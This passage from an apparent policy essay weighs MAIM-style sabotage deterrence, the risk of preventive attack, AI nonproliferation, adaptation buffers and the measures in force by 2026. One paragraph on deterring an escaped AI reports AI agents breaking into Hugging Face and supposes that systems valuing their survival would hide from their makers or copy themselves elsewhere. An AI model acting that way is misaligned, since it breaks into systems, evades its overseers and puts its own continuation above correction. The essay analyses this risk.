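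There is also some doubt that anybody would carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a 2018 American nuclear policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk domination by American AI than nuclear war. Most people also regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such attitudes to change, as they did towards nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be changing already, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But neither of the countries it attacked has nuclear weapons, and Iran was fighting a war rather than trying to stop a superintelligence.

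Delaney later estimated the probabilities in this argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it will then attack, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Their product is about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But Delaney counts an attack only if it causes a six-month delay, so the first two estimates already imply a 42% chance of that delay. The 25% is the chance that China causes the delay and the United States then backs down.

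### The danger of preventive attack

A country launches a preventive attack when it thinks war now is better than weakness later. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND studied whether general AI would tempt states to do this. Their paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the conditions that make such attacks more likely. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also finds that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on general AI than to prevent another country's.

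Burdette and Demelash argue that a country with general AI is more likely to attack a country that is behind than the reverse. This is plausible because the leader knows what the technology can do and may have used it to strengthen its forces, while the follower has to guess and acts from a weaker position. If they are right, MAIM focuses on the less likely danger, an attack by the follower on the leader. A sanctioned state that was slowly catching up might have more to fear from the leader.

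The leader would find such an attack easier to justify if it thought the follower was mad. In June 2002 President George W. Bush argued that containment could not work against "unbalanced dictators" with weapons of mass destruction, who might fire them or secretly give them to terrorists. He invaded Iraq nine months later and found no such weapons. A government that believes threats cannot restrain an enemy starts to see force as the only option, so wrongly calling a ruler irrational can cause a war.

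RAND also finds that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe that general AI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect the first country to keep its lead. Citing this finding, the newsletter *Import AI* warns that people who advise governments could make war more likely by explaining how powerful AI may become. MAIM has the same difficulty, because its threats are credible only if governments hold these beliefs. Without them, no government would risk a war to stop a data centre.

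Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could lead to mistaken attacks, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states will spy on each other and plan sabotage anyway, so it is safer for them to discuss red lines and agree on small steps before large ones. This is a fair reply to critics who write as if the alternative to MAIM were peace. It is less convincing as a defence of public threats, because a leader who has promised to attack may feel obliged to do so even on poor evidence.

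Sanctioned states could also be the attackers. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has little hope of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes might even prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their models.

### Deterring a sanctioned state

Sabotage should work better against a small country than against a superpower. North Korea or Iran could hide a few servers but not a leading data centre, which a handful of missiles could destroy. A government with few chips would also take much longer to replace them.

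Even so, the setback might be temporary. In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Iraq had nearly finished. Saddam Hussein responded with a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. A country that lost its main data centre might likewise spread its remaining chips among ordinary buildings and run models that others had trained. Its AI would then be weaker but much harder to find.

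Other countries would also be much less willing to bomb North Korea than Iran, because North Korea could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Threats against Kim Jong Un's rule might still restrain him, but only if he believed he would be safe after giving way. He has reason to doubt that, because Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons program and was later overthrown and killed. *Refining MAIM* suggests combining threats with credible assurances and a share of AI's benefits.

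Rulers like Kim may also hold back without any threat from abroad. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) compares controlling a powerful AI to controlling an army. Gunitsky describes how autocrats who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty rather than ability, divide up command and stop units from sharing information. They accept a weaker army because these measures keep them in power. A dictator who won't trust a competent general should be open to the argument that a superintelligence is even more dangerous. The argument will fail if he thinks that a machine, unlike a general, has no ambitions of its own.

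### What does a cult have to lose?

Gunitsky argues that deterrence requires collateral, meaning something valuable that the other side can destroy. States once had what the political scientist John Herz called a "hard shell", because an enemy had to defeat their armies before it could reach their cities. Bombers and nuclear missiles removed that protection. Nuclear deterrence works because each country's cities became hostages for its good behaviour. Gunitsky thinks terrorist groups are much harder to deter than states.

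But having something to lose is not enough to deter an actor. At its height, Islamic State had territory and a large income, yet it provoked a coalition of powerful countries, and by 2019 it had lost all its territory in Iraq and Syria.

Aum Shinrikyo also had a lot to lose. It destroyed most of its sarin for fear of discovery, but once its leaders knew that a police raid was coming, they attacked the Tokyo subway. By then they expected to lose everything, so the police had nothing to threaten them with. Deterring a group like this may require leaving it a way to avoid losing everything, but no government could have let Aum keep its chemical weapons.

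Governments can sometimes deter the suppliers a group depends on. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President Bush said that the United States would hold it "fully accountable" if it passed nuclear weapons or material to anyone. North Korea had far more to lose than any terrorist who might have bought a bomb from it. The same approach could make a cloud company or a chip dealer more careful about its customers. This approach would do little about open-weight models, because the company that publishes one doesn't choose who downloads it.

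An AI that has escaped control has even less to lose than a cult, because it has no territory, population or industry. Gunitsky doubts that anything could have deterred the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. People could threaten to switch such a system off, but that works only if the system expects the threat and values its own continued operation. Gunitsky asks whether this applies to a system that can copy itself to another server. A system that does value its survival has as much reason to hide from its makers as to obey them. Threats can deter a ruler from building such a system, but are much less likely to restrain the system once it exists.

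### Denying the means

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose keeping the technology out of reach of actors who can't be deterred. Governments would track advanced chips so that smugglers could not divert them, AI companies would guard their models' weights against theft, and safeguards would stop the models from helping with attacks. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that rival powers could cooperate on chips because each wants the other to keep track of its own, just as the United States wants Russia to keep track of its nuclear material.

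Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that AI could soon make terrible attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them. Toner argues that building the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, so governments can keep track of the few projects that could do it, but that any fixed level of ability soon becomes cheap.

Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors would have to watch only large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Permanently preventing misuse of AI would require similar intrusion and would still fail. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have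 taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and that they worked as well as they did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

How far this objection applies depends on what an attacker wants. Someone trying to make a known virus needs only a fixed level of ability, so restrictions will eventually fail. A government seeking a decisive strategic advantage needs to be ahead of everyone else, which takes a great many of the best chips. Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping somebody who wants eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build a data centre with hundreds of thousands. Chip controls could therefore keep North Korea from dominating anyone long after they can no longer stop it from running a dangerous model.

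Loss of control is harder to fit into this argument. An AI needs some fixed level of ability to escape from its owner, so an AI that can escape should also become cheap to build in time, unless defences improve. Toner says that the case against nonproliferation does not cover this danger. She is much less confident that people could adapt to it, since nobody has experience of machines more capable than themselves.

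MAIM also conflicts with one of these measures. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of security, so that rivals can see what the companies are doing and sabotage it without using missiles. But North Korea has some of the world's most successful hackers, and a gap that lets China in might let North Korea in too. Companies could reduce the conflict by protecting model weights very strictly while leaving their power supplies and cooling easy to attack, but that would not give rivals much insight into what the models could do.

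### Using the delay

Toner would treat the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its spread as an "adaptation buffer" for society to prepare. Hospitals and power companies could repair their computer systems, and governments could stockpile protective equipment, watch for new diseases and prepare vaccines that work against many viruses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling what developers build becomes less feasible as their number grows, and that it hinders good uses as well as bad ones.

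This is also deterrence by denial, so it could discourage a group that does not fear punishment. It protects people even from attackers who ignore their chances of success, and it does not require anyone to identify them. Frelinger and Mueller apply similar reasoning to governments, and want to make the American AI industry resilient enough that a rival would gain little from attacking it.

The difficulty is having enough time to build defences. Suppose experts can predict a dangerous ability six months before it appears, and open-weight models acquire it six months afterwards. That leaves a year to prepare, so if the defences take 18 months to build, people will be exposed for six months. Predicting the ability three months earlier and delaying its spread by three months would close the gap. Toner favours limited restrictions for this purpose, so the dispute with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang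 is partly about how long restrictions should last.

But the buffer is already short, because open-weight models are only months behind the best ones at hacking. A software company can fix a weakness in days, while replacing old equipment in a national power grid takes years. Toner admits that if AI advances very fast and several dangers arrive together, adaptation may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. The forecasts of November 2026 describe roughly that situation. They are a reason to start preparing sooner, but they also strengthen the case for restrictions that give people even a few more months to prepare.

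### Which measures are in force

In late 2026 governments had adopted only parts of this programme. The United States still barred sales of advanced chips to Russia, Iran and North Korea, but had loosened its controls on exports to China. Methods for tracking chips after their sale were less developed. In December 2025 Nvidia described software that could show where its chips were, but customers could choose whether to install it.

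Companies remained largely responsible for protecting their own models. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general models to protect those models adequately against cyberattack, but neither law specifies how to stop a determined state.

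The American government had also begun to intervene in who could use new models. In August 2026 Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that its involvement in assessing advanced models had gone from "non-existent" to much more active in a chaotic six to eight weeks. The interviewer mentioned security restrictions on models including Anthropic's Mythos. An article in Lawfare says some government review is probably necessary, but criticises the process because its standards are unknown, its legal authority is disputed, and approval may depend as much on a company's relations with officials as on safety. It also argues that reviewing models before release misses the dangers of models that companies use internally. A thief could also steal a model before it is reviewed.

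None of these American measures stops a Chinese company from giving its models away. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by members of an unofficial American–Chinese dialogue that began in 2019, considers whether the two governments could work together against misuse. Both have reason to fear a terrorist with a powerful AI. But cooperation would have to cover open-weight models to make much difference, and China would then have to restrict one of the main ways its companies compete with American ones.
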